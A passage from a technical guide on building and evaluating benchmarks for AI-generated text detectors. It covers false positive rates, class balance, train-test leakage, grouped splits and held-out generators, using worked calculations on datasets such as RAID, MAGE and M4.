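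Real rates of machine writing vary widely. Xu and Malkin estimate language model use at under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. At those rates, the same detector would have a precision of at most 67% on Prolific and at least 98.6% on Mechanical Turk. *NormDetect* (2026) cites an estimate that about 35% of new websites published by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted, which would give a precision of 91%. The website figure is only a rough guide because it comes from classifying texts, and it includes texts that people wrote with some AI help.

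When machine texts are rare, lowering the FPR improves precision much more than raising the TPR does. If one text in twenty is machine-generated, a detector that caught every machine text but kept the 5% FPR would still have a precision of only 51%. A detector with a TPR of 90% would need an FPR of about 0.25% to reach 95% precision. One that caught only half the machine texts would reach 96% at an FPR of 0.1%.

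Some recent papers therefore report results at much lower false positive rates (FPRs) than RAID's 5%. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) gives the true positive rate at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%, on the grounds that deployed detectors use fixed thresholds and false accusations are harmful. *NormDetect* sets its threshold for an FPR of 0.1% using only human texts, which avoids guessing the class ratio.

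These calculations assume that the TPR and FPR measured on the benchmark also hold for the new texts. If the essays come from English learners and the benchmark's human texts come from newspapers, the formula will give a precise but wrong answer.

### How many human texts a low false positive rate needs

If a detector's true FPR is p, the standard error of the rate measured on n human texts is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

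At p = 1%, this is 1.0 percentage point with 100 texts, 0.31 with 1,000 and 0.10 with 10,000.

The formula gives a standard error of zero if the detector makes no mistakes, which is too optimistic. A better approach is to find the highest true error rate, p, that would still give a 5% chance of a perfect result. The chance of no errors in n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Zero errors in 300 texts therefore rule out an FPR above about 1% with 95% confidence.

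| FPR to establish | Human texts needed if there are no errors | Human texts needed for a standard error of one fifth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 475 |
| 1% | 300 | 2,475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 24,975 |

The last column is the number of human texts needed to expect about 25 false positives. By that standard, RAID's 14,971 human texts are enough for a false positive rate of 1% but not for 0.1%.

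*MAGE*'s test on unfamiliar domains and GPT-4 has far fewer human texts. Li and colleagues sampled 200 texts from each of four datasets, and the released set contains 762 human texts. A detector with a true FPR of 1% would make about eight mistakes on them, and its measured FPR would have a standard error of 0.36 percentage points. Eight mistakes would be compatible with any true rate from roughly 0.5% to 2%. If a detector made no mistakes, that would show only that its true rate is probably below 0.39%. The set is too small to confirm an FPR of 0.1%, since a detector with a true rate of 0.3% would still have a one in ten chance of making no mistakes.

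The set is large enough to show when a detector is bad. MAGE's own Longformer wrongly flagged 47.5% of the set's human texts at the default threshold, with a standard error of only 1.8 points.

Splitting a test set by domain makes the problem worse. RAID's hidden test set has 200 human texts and 6,800 machine texts in each of eight domains, and *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* sets a separate threshold for each detector in each domain. An FPR of 5% on 200 texts means ten false positives, so each threshold depends on the ten or so highest-scoring human texts. On new texts from the same source, the true FPR could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. This uncertainty hardly matters for the competition's leading detectors, which catch nearly all the machine texts, but it could reorder detectors in the middle of the table.

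These are also best cases, because the formulas assume that the texts are independent. Reviews from one website tend to be written in similar ways, so a detector that misjudges one may misjudge many. MAGE's 762 texts are therefore closer to four independent observations than to 762 when used to predict how a detector will do in a new domain.

### Balance within domain, length and source

A corpus can be balanced overall and still let a detector predict the class from text length alone. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts. If 700 of the short texts are machine-written and 300 are human-written, and the long texts are the reverse, labeling every short text as machine and every long text as human is right 70% of the time. The same can happen with domains, languages and sources.

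The class balance in MAGE's training split varies by domain, so a classifier could improve its accuracy slightly by recognising the domain alone. The split contains 32,321 human and 21,048 machine texts based on Yelp reviews, but 3,129 human and 25,584 machine texts based on HellaSwag, a set of short everyday scenarios. A classifier that always gave the more common answer for each domain would classify 74.6% of the training texts correctly, compared with 71.2% for one that always answered "machine". Li and colleagues kept the classes nearly equal within each domain of the test split, so this strategy would gain almost nothing there.

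A much more serious case comes from the 2025 COLING competition, described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025). The organisers gave entrants a "dev-test" set to check how well their detectors generalised before the final test. Its class sizes are reasonably balanced, with 13,371 human texts and 19,186 machine texts, but all the human texts come from RAID and all the machine texts come from another collection, LLM-DetectAIve.

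| Part | Source | Human | Machine | Accuracy of always answering "machine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev-test | RAID | 13,371 | 0 | 0% |
| Dev-test | LLM-DetectAIve | 0 | 19,186 | 100% |
| Final test | CUDRT (news, theses and others) | 12,287 | 10,691 | 46.5% |
| Final test | IELTS (English-test essays) | 11,382 | 13,318 | 53.9% |
| Final test | NLPeer (peer reviews) | 5,326 | 5,376 | 50.2% |
| Final test | PeerSum (peer reviews) | 5,080 | 6,995 | 57.9% |
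| Final test | MixSet (emails, game reviews, speeches and others) | 600 | 2,886 | 82.8% |

On the dev-test set, a program that could tell the two collections apart by any difference in subject, length or line breaks would score 100% without detecting anything specific to machine writing. The number of human texts also exactly matches the number in RAID's public training part, so these texts presumably include RAID's recipes and poems.

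The organisers' baseline, a RoBERTa classifier, classified 83.1% of the dev-test texts correctly, so the flaw did not make the set trivial for a detector trained on other data. But an entrant who chose between two models by their dev-test scores might have picked the one better at telling RAID texts from LLM-DetectAIve texts. Entrants could also have trained on the dev-test set, because the organisers released its labels when the final phase began.

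All five sources in the final test set contain both classes, so it avoids this flaw. MixSet is still so unbalanced that always answering "machine" would have scored 82.8% on it. This probably explains why the two lowest-ranked teams scored 80.8% and 82.3% on MixSet, far above the winner's 48.0%, a result the organisers call surprising. The two teams' detectors probably labelled nearly everything in MixSet as machine-generated, although their results on CUDRT show that they did not do this on every source.

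The winner's score of 48.0% still shows a real weakness. Even if its detector had misjudged all 600 human texts in MixSet, it could have caught at most 58% of the machine-generated texts.

The competition's training data may have caused a different error, in which detectors flag too many human essays as machine-written. Its student essays include 2,162 human texts and 40,973 machine ones, so a classifier could learn to favor the machine label, which is correct for 95% of them. The final test included IELTS essays, nearly half of them human-written, and the baseline classified only 63.4% of the IELTS essays correctly. Wang and colleagues attribute this low accuracy to the difference between the native speakers who wrote the training essays and the English learners who wrote the test essays. The imbalance in the training data is at least as plausible an explanation. Accuracy alone cannot show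 which is right, because either would cause a detector to flag too many human essays.

A builder can avoid such problems by fixing the number of texts in every combination of class, domain and source. *CEAID* (2025), a benchmark for Central European languages, does this for class, domain and language. For each language, the training set has 986 texts in each of four groups (human and machine, news and social media). But each group can only be as large as the smallest one, which leaves only 250 human test texts per domain and language. A detector that flags none of those 250 texts could still have an FPR as high as 1.2%.

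Text length needs to be checked separately from class counts. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* uses 4,000 human and 4,000 machine texts in each of four domains, but text length varies so much between domains that the researchers analyse length bands separately. A dataset builder can also balance length between the classes by sorting each domain's texts into length bands and drawing equal numbers of human and machine texts from each band. Cutting every text to the same number of words is simpler but discards the ends of long texts.

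### Ways to rebalance a corpus

**Adding more human text** is the only remedy that makes the FPR more precise. For Yelp, Li and colleagues began with 1,000 human reviews and generated 26,235 machine texts from them. They then collected more reviews, for a total of 37,706, and used the additional ones to fill the validation and test splits first. This is the right priority because an unbalanced training split is easier to correct later than a small test split.

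In *M4GT-Bench*, Wang and colleagues added 64,269 human texts to the 17,180 that had machine counterparts. They call this "up-sampling", although the term usually means duplicating existing examples. The added texts have no machine counterparts, so the human and machine classes may cover different topics. Wang and colleagues also describe removing stray line breaks from the added texts, but they don't mention doing the same for the original human texts. If the originals kept their stray line breaks, the formatting is inconsistent within the human class.

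Adding human text carelessly can replace one imbalance with another. Macko and colleagues balanced their social-media training data with human posts in 40 languages, but the machine texts covered only 22. Unless they obtained machine texts in the other 18 from elsewhere, a classifier could learn to label every post in those languages as human.

**Downsampling** by deleting machine texts at random is easy but wastes data. *Domain Gating Ensemble Networks for AI-Generated Text Detection* balances MAGE's training split within each domain, which leaves 84,332 texts per class and discards almost half of the split. Li and colleagues tested a simpler version, cutting the machine texts to the overall number of human ones and retraining their Longformer. The last row below shows how much its results on the full data varied over five training runs.

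| Training data | Human texts recognised | Machine texts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (95,596 human, 236,554 machine) | 82.80% | 98.27% | 0.99 |
| Downsampled to 1:1 | 85.38% | 92.95% | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation over five runs on the full data | 2.38 points | 0.25 points | 0.002 |

The gain on human texts could be chance variation between training runs, but the loss on machine texts is far too large to explain that way. Downsampling therefore seems to have done more harm than good, though the cause may be the smaller amount of training data rather than the class ratio.

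An unbalanced training split mostly shifts a classifier's scores without changing the order of the texts, so a different threshold can often correct for this. MAGE's training split has 2.47 machine texts for every human one. If a text fits both classes equally well, an ideal classifier trained on balanced data would give it a score of 0.5, and one trained on MAGE would give it 2.47/3.47, or 0.71. The best threshold should therefore move from 0.5 to 0.71. Drayson and colleagues trained a detector on MAGE and found that its best threshold was 0.867. They attribute its bias towards "machine" to the unbalanced data, but the class ratio can account for only part of the shift from 0.5 to 0.867.

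A detector's builder can keep every text and use class weights, which make errors on the rarer class count for more during training. With RAID's ratio, an error on a human text would count 34 times as much as an error on a machine text. In the RAID competition, the team Leidos entered the same kind of classifier with and without weights. At a false positive rate of 5%, the weighted version detected 99.4% of machine texts and the unweighted version 99.1%.

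Nearly all of that gain came from reviews, where the rate rose from 96.2% to 98.6%, but it is unclear whether the weights caused it. Reviews have the fewest human training texts in RAID, 943 compared with nearly 1,800 in other domains, which could explain why weighting would help there. But in another pair of Leidos entries, which also predicted the generator, weighting lowered the rate on reviews from 96.5% to 95.9%. The competition set a new threshold for every detector, which would hide most of the benefit if weighting mainly shifts the scores. Weights may matter more for a detector with a fixed threshold.

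Repeating human texts in the training data has much the same effect as weighting them, but the detector is more likely to memorise them. If copies of a text fall in both the training and evaluation data, the detector is also scored on text it has already seen. Another RAID team, USTC-BUPT, made four altered copies of each human text by replacing words with synonyms, then cut the machine texts to twice the number of human ones. Its detector caught 98.1% of machine texts.

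This method could have taught the detector to treat odd synonyms as a sign of human writing. RAID includes machine texts with swapped synonyms, and the detector still caught 97.4% of those, so any such effect was small. The team also used a larger model and a special loss function, so it is unclear how much the copies helped.

Dugan and colleagues kept one machine text in RAID for each combination of human text, generator and decoding setting. The dataset is therefore very unbalanced as a whole but exactly 1:1 for any one generator and decoding setting, with the same subjects in both classes. Anyone who wants a balanced set can draw one of the 34 machine versions of each human text. But every comparison uses the same human texts, so an unusual set of human abstracts would distort the results for all the generators.

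### A natural ratio or 1:1

Builders who choose a class ratio usually aim for 1:1. Accuracy is then easy to interpret, since guessing gives 50%, and neither class dominates macro-F1. Anyone who needs the precision for a particular school or website can calculate it from the TPR and FPR. Publishing the counts for every group of texts also helps. *Mixture of Detectors* (Lekkala, Annepaka et al., 2025) reports 40,000 human and 40,000 machine texts, but its table of domains lists 10,000 human texts in each of five domains, so the human-to-machine ratio could be 1:1 or 5:4.

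The argument for a natural ratio is that most readers will never recalculate precision for one themselves. Someone who sees "95% precision" on a balanced benchmark will probably assume that 95% of flags are correct in practice. A test set with one machine-generated text in twenty would show the much lower figure directly.

If false accusations are the main concern, a natural ratio with few machine texts makes better use of a fixed number of texts than a balanced set. With 4,500 texts split 1:1, the standard error is 0.21 percentage points for a false positive rate of 1% and 0.63 points for a true positive rate of 90%. With 4,275 human and 225 machine texts, the standard errors are 0.15 and 2.0 points.

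There is no single natural ratio of human to machine text. A dataset that matched new websites in mid-2025 would have the wrong ratio for most classrooms, and probably for websites a year later. Verified human text is also scarcer than machine text, so a dataset that is 95% human would be expensive to build.

The best compromise is probably to balance the training and test sets differently. Training data should be close to 1:1 within each domain, source and length band, or be weighted to the same effect. The test set should contain as many verified human texts as the builder can collect, even if they outnumber the machine texts. The builder can then report TPR and FPR with the number of texts used to calculate each, along with precision at a few stated shares of machine text, such as 5%, 20% and 50%.

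## Dividing the texts into training and test sets without leakage

The simplest way to split a cleaned, balanced corpus is to shuffle the rows and use, say, the first 80% for training and the rest for testing. This works if the rows are independent, but in a detection corpus they rarely are. The corpus may contain several copies of one human abstract and dozens of machine-generated versions of it, and another team may have used the same abstract in a different benchmark.

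Leakage occurs when information about the test texts reaches a detector before the test. It can change a detector's score without changing how well the detector recognises machine writing. There are five common routes:

| Route | Example | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and near copies | The same human abstract is in both the training part and the test part | Keeping copies together |
| A human text and its machine partner | A detector trains on the real abstract, and the test includes ChatGPT's version | Keeping partners together |
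| Shared prompts or topics | Both parts contain essays on driverless cars | Holding out whole topics |
| Corpora that reuse one another's human texts | A detector trains on M4, and the "new" test corpus borrowed texts from M4 | Comparing the corpora |
| A language model's own training | The model inside the detector saw the human test texts years earlier | Testing on texts newer than the model |

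### One abstract stored five times

M4's arXiv data contains duplicate human abstracts. Wang and colleagues paired 3,000 human abstracts with 3,000 texts from each generator. In their 2026 audit, *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that the combined data has 15,000 human rows but only about 3,000 different human abstracts, because each one is stored once for every one of the five generators.

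Suppose somebody shuffles these rows and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. Each human row in the test set has four copies elsewhere, and each copy has a 20% chance of also landing in the test set. The chance that all four do is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so about 99.8% of the time the detector has trained on at least one exact copy of the test text.

M4's splits may not prevent this. For each generator, Wang and colleagues set aside 500 human texts for development and 500 for testing, which leaves about 2,000 for training. If these sets were drawn independently for each generator and the five training files were then merged, a test abstract would have a two in three chance of being in each of the other four generators' training files, and a 98.8% chance (1 − (1/3)⁴) of being in at least one of them. Holding out the same 500 abstracts for every generator avoids the problem.

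One would expect this much copying to inflate scores. To test this, Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned two classifiers on each of their ten subsets, first with a random split and then with one that kept near-copies together in either the training set or the test set.

| Macro-F1 | Random split | Copies kept together |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, mean of ten subsets | 0.986 | 0.981 |
| DeBERTa, mean of ten subsets | 0.884 | 0.878 |
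| DeBERTa, M4 arXiv only | 0.740 | 0.687 |

The averages fell by only 0.005 and 0.006, and some subsets improved. Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that duplication did not measurably inflate the scores.

There are several likely reasons. Memorising copies could hardly improve RoBERTa's score on the arXiv abstracts, because line breaks already revealed the labels (the audit's surface probe scored 0.995 there without using any words). Only the human texts have copies, so memorising them can't help with the machine-generated half of the test set. Three passes through the training data may also be too few for a classifier to memorise many individual abstracts, especially if it can fit most of the labels with more general cues.

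The result is also weaker than the averages suggest. In six of the ten subsets, fewer than 3% of texts have a near-copy, so the two kinds of split are nearly identical. DeBERTa's loss on M4's arXiv abstracts was 0.053, which, averaged over ten subsets, accounts for nearly all of its average loss. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute the 0.053 to random variation between training runs, which is plausible with only three runs per condition. Still, the experiment can't rule out that leakage inflates scores by a few points in heavily duplicated data.

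Copies could matter more for a detector that compares each new text with a database of examples, because looking up an exact copy is much easier than memorising it through fine-tuning. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* describes one such detector, FAID.

Duplication makes a dataset look larger and better balanced than it is, even if it doesn't affect the scores. M4's arXiv subset has 15,000 rows in each class, but the human rows contain only about 3,000 different texts, a fifth as many as the machine rows. A false positive rate measured on all 15,000 human rows is therefore only as precise as one measured on 3,000 texts. If the true rate is 1%, the standard error is 0.18 percentage points, rather than the 0.08 calculated from 15,000 rows.

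### A human text and its machine partner

In *Beyond Binary*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 16,076 newspaper articles and had a model make three versions of each: one written from the headline and other details, one polished from the original, and one continued from the article's opening. They split the 64,304 texts at random in a ratio of 7:2:1. If they shuffled individual texts, as their description suggests, 97.3% of the human test articles have at least one machine version in the training set (1 − 0.3³).

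When an article and its polished version are split between the training and test sets, it is unclear whether the overlap helps a detector. The two versions share most of their content but have different labels, so a detector that had memorised the subject would tend to give both the same label and get one wrong. If it had memorised the exact wording, however, it might detect the changes.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the trained detectors on New York Times articles from 2024 and new machine versions of them, none of which had a partner in the training data. F1 scores for identifying the model's role fell from 99.8–99.9 to 97.1–98.8. Unless the 2024 texts were easier for some other reason, leakage between partners added at most about three points, and some of the drop probably comes from the articles being newer. Keeping partners together is still worth doing because it takes almost no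 effort.

### Holding out whole topics

Two texts on the same topic can cause leakage even if they share no sentences. The January 2026 study *AI Generated Text Detection* combined HC3 with DAIGT v2, a set of short essays by people and various models, for a total of 124,195 texts on 20 topics. The researchers started with a random split, but even logistic regression on word frequencies scored implausibly well. They concluded that the model was learning each topic's vocabulary, so they instead assigned five whole topics to training, eight to validation and seven to the test set.

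| Detector | Accuracy on the seven test topics | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always "human" | 73.0% | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 82.87% | – |
| BiLSTM, a recurrent neural network | 88.86% | 0.94 |
| DistilBERT | 88.11% | 0.96 |

Logistic regression classified 99.22% of its training texts correctly, 16 percentage points more than on the test topics. A classifier nearly always does better on the texts it was trained on, however the data are split, so this gap does not measure topic leakage. To isolate the effect of topic, the researchers would have to compare test scores from a random split and a topic split of similar size and class balance, but they don't report a score for the random split.

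Their diagnosis may be right, but a very high score from word frequencies does not prove leakage. In the audit by Voznyuk and Grabovoy, a classifier that used only words scored 0.999 on GPABench2, probably because ChatGPT's vocabulary is distinctive. Topic words help a classifier only if some topics contain mostly human texts and others mostly machine texts. HC3 has human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, so the topic alone should reveal little about whether an answer is human or machine-written. DAIGT may be less balanced by topic, and a table of class counts by topic would help to check this.

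The choice of held-out topics also affects measured accuracy. DistilBERT had trained on none of these topics, but its accuracy was about 95% on the eight used for validation and 88% on the seven used for testing. A single topic split can therefore make a detector look several percentage points better or worse by chance.

A better method is to hold out each domain in turn. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for every domain with the same pool of generators. On average, the detector had an AUROC of 0.934 and caught 58.8% of machine texts at an FPR of 1%. On MAGE's standard test, where the training data covered every domain, the figures were 0.982 and 80.1%.

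The share caught ranged from 27.4% for XSum news stories to 86.6% for arguments from a Reddit debating forum. Each figure is imprecise because a domain's test set has at most 500 human texts, so the threshold depends on about five of them. The average drop of 21 points is less likely to be due to chance. But MAGE domains differ in source, length and layout as well as topic, so even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of topic.

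A random split that keeps copies and partners in the same set estimates how well a detector will do on more texts of the kind it trained on, while a topic split estimates how well it will do on new topics. Both are useful, but builders should not present a random-split score as evidence of performance on new topics.

### A grouped split, step by step

The best way to keep related texts together is to divide groups of texts instead of rows. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* gives a simple example with peer reviews. The researchers grouped the reviews by paper before splitting them into training and validation parts, so that two reviews of the same paper could not land on opposite sides. A more general procedure is:

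1. Make a plain version of each text for comparison only, with lower-case letters, single spaces and no invisible characters.
2. Link texts that have the same source document. This connects a human text to its machine versions and to any paraphrased or edited copies.
3. Link texts that came from the same completed prompt.
4. Link texts whose Jaccard similarity is at least 0.8.
5. Put all texts that are connected, directly or through other texts, into one group.
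6. Shuffle the groups with a recorded random seed and assign each whole group to one part, keeping track of the number of human and machine texts.
7. Check that no link crosses from one part to another.

Jaccard similarity compares the sets of short word sequences in two texts. If A and B are the sets of all five-word sequences in each text, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Comparing every pair directly is slow, since 30,000 texts make about 450 million pairs. MinHash speeds this up by giving each text a short signature. It applies a hash function, which turns each sequence into an arbitrary number, and keeps the smallest number for each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. With 128 hash functions, the share of matches estimates a similarity of 0.8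 with a standard error of about 0.035. A program can then use the signatures to find likely matches without checking every pair.

Here is an invented corpus of ten texts:

| Text | Class | Source document | Other link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | human | abstract A | 0.86 similar to text 3 |
| 2 | machine | abstract A | |
| 3 | human | abstract B | 0.86 similar to text 1 |
| 4 | machine | abstract B | |
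| 5 | human | abstract C | |
| 6 | machine | abstract C | |
| 7 | human | abstract D | |
| 8 | machine | abstract D | |
| 9 | machine | none | same prompt as text 10 |
| 10 | machine | none | same prompt as text 9 |

Texts 1 and 2 share a source document, as do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Texts 1 and 3 are near-copies, perhaps because one is a revised version of the same paper posted under a new identifier, so texts 1 to 4 become one group. Texts 2 and 4 have no direct link, but they belong together because their human originals do. Texts 9 and 10 share a prompt. The groups are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} and {9, 10}.

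For an 80/20 split, the test set needs two of the ten texts. Group {9, 10} is the right size but has no human text, so the builder picks at random between {5, 6} and {7, 8}. If {7, 8} becomes the test set, the training set has three human and five machine texts. Picking two texts at random without regard to groups would have split linked texts between the two sets in 42 of the 45 possible cases.

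Similarity alone would miss many altered copies. In a 200-word text, changing five well-spaced words lowers the Jaccard similarity to 0.77. *Attacking Only Half the Data* measured the similarity between altered texts and their originals in three-character sequences. It was 0.69 after synonym replacement, 0.50 after paraphrasing and 0.00 after the insertion of invisible characters, though removing those characters restored it to 0.999. The source identifier catches all of these cases, so it is worth storing with every text.

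Linking too many texts together is also a problem. The prompt in step 3 has to be the completed one, including the title, because M4 uses only a few prompt templates for each generator, and linking texts by template would join most of the corpus into one group. Linking by topic causes a milder version of this problem. The dataset that combines HC3 and DAIGT has only 20 topics of very unequal size, so if each topic had been kept in one part, the size and class balance of the parts could not have been chosen freely.

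### The swapped labels in DetectRL

Creating a split can introduce labelling errors even without leakage. Each record in DetectRL's source corpus contains a human text, a machine text and six altered versions of each. Converting these records into training and evaluation files produced the false "human" labels described earlier, which would give even a perfect detector an FPR of 33% on one evaluation set.

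The share of false labels is almost exactly one third in both that evaluation set and the matching training set, which suggests that a script mislabeled one kind of text in both files rather than that someone made scattered mistakes. If so, the error would be harder to notice, because a detector could learn from the training file that this kind of machine text counts as "human" and then be marked correct for repeating the mistake on the evaluation file.

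*Attacking Only Half the Data* uses its own sampling program, which checks the labels on every run by comparing three-character sequences and rejects any sample that fails. Dataset builders should run the same check on their finished files, because checking only the source corpus would not have revealed this error.

### Human texts that pass from one corpus to the next

A grouped split protects against leakage only within one corpus. Many benchmarks take their human texts from earlier benchmarks, so a detector trained on one corpus can be tested on the same texts in a supposedly independent one.

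The best-documented lineage runs from M4 to the competition that Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 8*, describe, and on to the COLING competition of 2025. The audit by Voznyuk and Grabovoy shows how the arXiv part changed:

| Version | Human rows | Machine rows | Generators | Texts with a near-copy in the same subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 5 | 49.5% |
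| SemEval-2024 | 15,498 | 11,999 | 4 | 0.01% |
| COLING 2025 | 22,484 | 30,684 | 12 | 15.7% |

M4's 49.5% is about what one would expect if nearly every human row had a copy and no machine row did. The SemEval organisers replaced the repeated abstracts with different ones, which almost eliminated the problem. Copies reappeared in the COLING version, perhaps because its organisers merged overlapping files.

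Copies within the SemEval abstracts could not have affected that competition's final English test, which contained only student essays. The risk is greater when someone trains on M4, tests on the SemEval or COLING abstracts and treats them as new data. Voznyuk and Grabovoy avoided this in their transfer experiments by removing every test text that had a near-copy in the training subset.

Texts are also reused outside this family. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a training corpus of 1.55 million rows, of which 438,305 are human texts added from M4's Wikipedia and WikiHow collections to balance the classes. M4 has only 31,102 human WikiHow texts, so unless some repeat, more than 400,000 of the added texts must be Wikipedia articles, about 6% of M4's Wikipedia collection. If a later benchmark samples the same collection at random, a detector trained on this corpus can be expected to have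 seen about one in sixteen of the benchmark's human articles.

*DAMASHA* (Teja, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) takes its human texts from M4, MAGE and the news dataset XSum. MAGE already includes XSum stories, so a corpus that combines them could contain the same story twice. To prevent leakage, *DAMASHA* keeps human sources or articles separate between the training and test sets, and discards any pair of texts across the split that shares more than 30% of its word sequences. These rules are sensible for its own split, but they don't prevent leakage when someone trains a detector on *DAMASHA* and tests it on MAGE.

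In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, before training on several benchmarks together, the researchers deleted every training text that shared a run of 30 tokens with a text in the held-out benchmark. This filter catches a long shared passage even when the rest of the two texts differs. For example, a machine continuation that keeps a long human opening would match the original article, although their Jaccard similarity might be far below 0.8. The filter can't match texts shorter than 30 tokens, and it can miss copies with a word changed every few lines.

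It is unclear how much such overlap affects scores, and the effect may be small. M4, MAGE and HC3 all include human answers from the Reddit forum ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations. A detector trained on MAGE and tested on HC3 caught 92.4% of machine texts in the ELI5 part at an FPR of 1%. It did better on finance, at 97.2%, although MAGE has no finance domain. If the two corpora share any ELI5 answers, the detector gained no obvious advantage from them.

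### Texts that a language model has already seen

Many detectors contain a language model that somebody else trained on a huge collection of text. That collection may include the benchmark's human texts, and no split of the benchmark can prevent this.

Such exposure can lower a zero-shot detector's score. These detectors treat predictable text as a sign of machine writing, and text that a model has memorised is very predictable to it. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) cites the Declaration of Independence as a human text on which perplexity-based detectors fail for this reason. Emi and Spero sell a competing kind of detector, but the explanation follows from how perplexity works. A benchmark full of famous or widely copied texts could therefore overstate a zero-shot detector's FPR on new writing.

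For fine-tuned classifiers, exposure could have the opposite effect. If the underlying model has seen the human texts but not the newly generated ones, the classifier might learn to treat familiarity as a sign of human writing. It would then do well on the benchmark but worse on human texts written after the model's training. None of the experiments described here tests this directly.

Emi and Spero gathered some of their test texts by hand from websites, because rival commercial detectors had probably trained on the common public datasets. This is a reasonable precaution against test texts appearing in a detector's training data. It gives less protection against their appearing in the training data of the language models that detectors are built on, because all the human texts date from before 2021 and many were probably already online when developers trained those models.

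Cheng and colleagues tried to measure exposure by asking GPT-4o to identify the model's role in two sets of news articles. One set was based on articles from before 2019, which GPT-4o may have seen in training, and the other on articles from 2024, after its training data ended in October 2023. GPT-4o labelled almost all the polished versions of the older articles as human but made this mistake less often with the newer ones. Cheng and colleagues consider this proof that exposure affects its judgement.

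That conclusion is too strong because the older and newer articles differ in source as well as date. The older ones come from the New York Times and the Guardian, and the newer ones only from the New York Times. A fairer test would use articles that one newspaper published in the months just before and just after the model's training cutoff.

Testing only on recent human texts would avoid most exposure but make the human labels less certain. As a compromise, the builder can record the date of every human text and the training data cutoff of each detector's underlying model, then report the FPR separately for texts from before and after that cutoff. A large difference would be a reason to investigate exposure, although changes in how people write could also cause it.

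## Testing detectors on generators they were not trained on

A grouped split keeps copies of a test text, and texts paired with it, out of the training data, but the training and test sets usually still contain output from the same generators. In use, a detector also has to classify text from models that did not exist when it was trained. A benchmark can simulate this by including some generators only in the test set. The result then depends on how closely those generators resemble the ones in the training data, and on what else differs between the two sets.

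### Ways to hold a generator out

The simplest design leaves out one model at a time. For MAGE's 27 generators, a researcher would train 27 detectors, each on the output of 26 models, and test each detector on the model left out of its training data. This can be an easy test, because leaving out one of MAGE's four versions of LLaMA still leaves the other three in the training data.

Holding out a whole model family is a stricter test than holding out a single model, and for MAGE it takes only seven training runs. But models from different families can also produce similar text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* reports that leading language models usually mistake text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, and text from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's, possibly because some developers train their models on another company's output. If so, a detector trained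 on plenty of Claude text may detect Kimi text easily even though the Kimi family was held out.

A researcher can also train a detector on text from models available by a chosen date and test it on text from models released afterwards. This comes closest to real use, but later texts often come with new prompts and subjects, and then nobody can tell which change caused a drop in performance.

A crossed design separates the effects of generator and domain by testing the same detector in four conditions. If A(domain, generator) is its accuracy in each, the cost of a new generator in a familiar domain is

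A(seen, seen) − A(seen, unseen),

and its cost in a new domain is A(unseen, seen) − A(unseen, unseen). If the second cost is larger, the two changes do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest.

The two changes also cause different errors. A new generator affects only the machine-written texts. If the human texts and the threshold stay the same, the false positive rate (FPR) cannot change, so any loss must come from missed machine texts. A new domain changes both classes, so it can also cause false positives. Researchers can hide these false positives by setting a new threshold on each test set. To find the threshold that gives an FPR of 1% in a new domain, they need labelled human texts from that domain, which a user of the detector may not have. The FPR at the old threshold is therefore worth reporting too.

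### What earlier corpora taught

TuringBench (2021) had no held-out generators, but Uchendu and colleagues tested detectors on each of its 19 generators separately, against human text. Detectors did worst on GPT-3 and on FAIR_wmt20, a Facebook model, so a single average hid large differences between generators. Ready-made detectors also scored low on TuringBench, an early but uncontrolled test of detectors on unseen generators.

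M4 (Wang et al., 2023) trained detectors on one generator or domain and tested them on others. The detectors often labelled unfamiliar machine text as human. MAGE (2023) has eight "testbeds" of increasing difficulty. The first four draw training and test texts from the same sources, with either one or many domains and generators. The fifth holds out models from training, and the sixth holds out domains. The seventh pairs four new human datasets with GPT-4 text, and the eighth paraphrases everything in the seventh.

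*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (July 2026) used three of these testbeds to evaluate one RoBERTa classifier:

| MAGE test | Average recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same domains and generators as training | 89.2% | 0.982 |
| New datasets with GPT-4 text | 76.0% | 0.969 |
| The same texts, paraphrased | 68.6% | 0.782 |

On the GPT-4 testbed, average recall fell by 13 points while AUROC barely changed. The classifier still ranked most texts correctly, but its default threshold was poorly set for this testbed. The human datasets and the generator both changed, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which caused the drop. The human texts are the more likely cause, since MAGE's own Longformer wrongly flagged nearly half of them.

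The SemEval-2024 competition held out different generators at different stages. Entrants developed their detectors with text from BLOOMZ, an open model absent from the training data, and the final test introduced GPT-4. This is sensible because a generator is no longer unseen once entrants have tuned a detector on it. But the final English test consisted entirely of student essays, so it also tested how detectors handled a change of domain.

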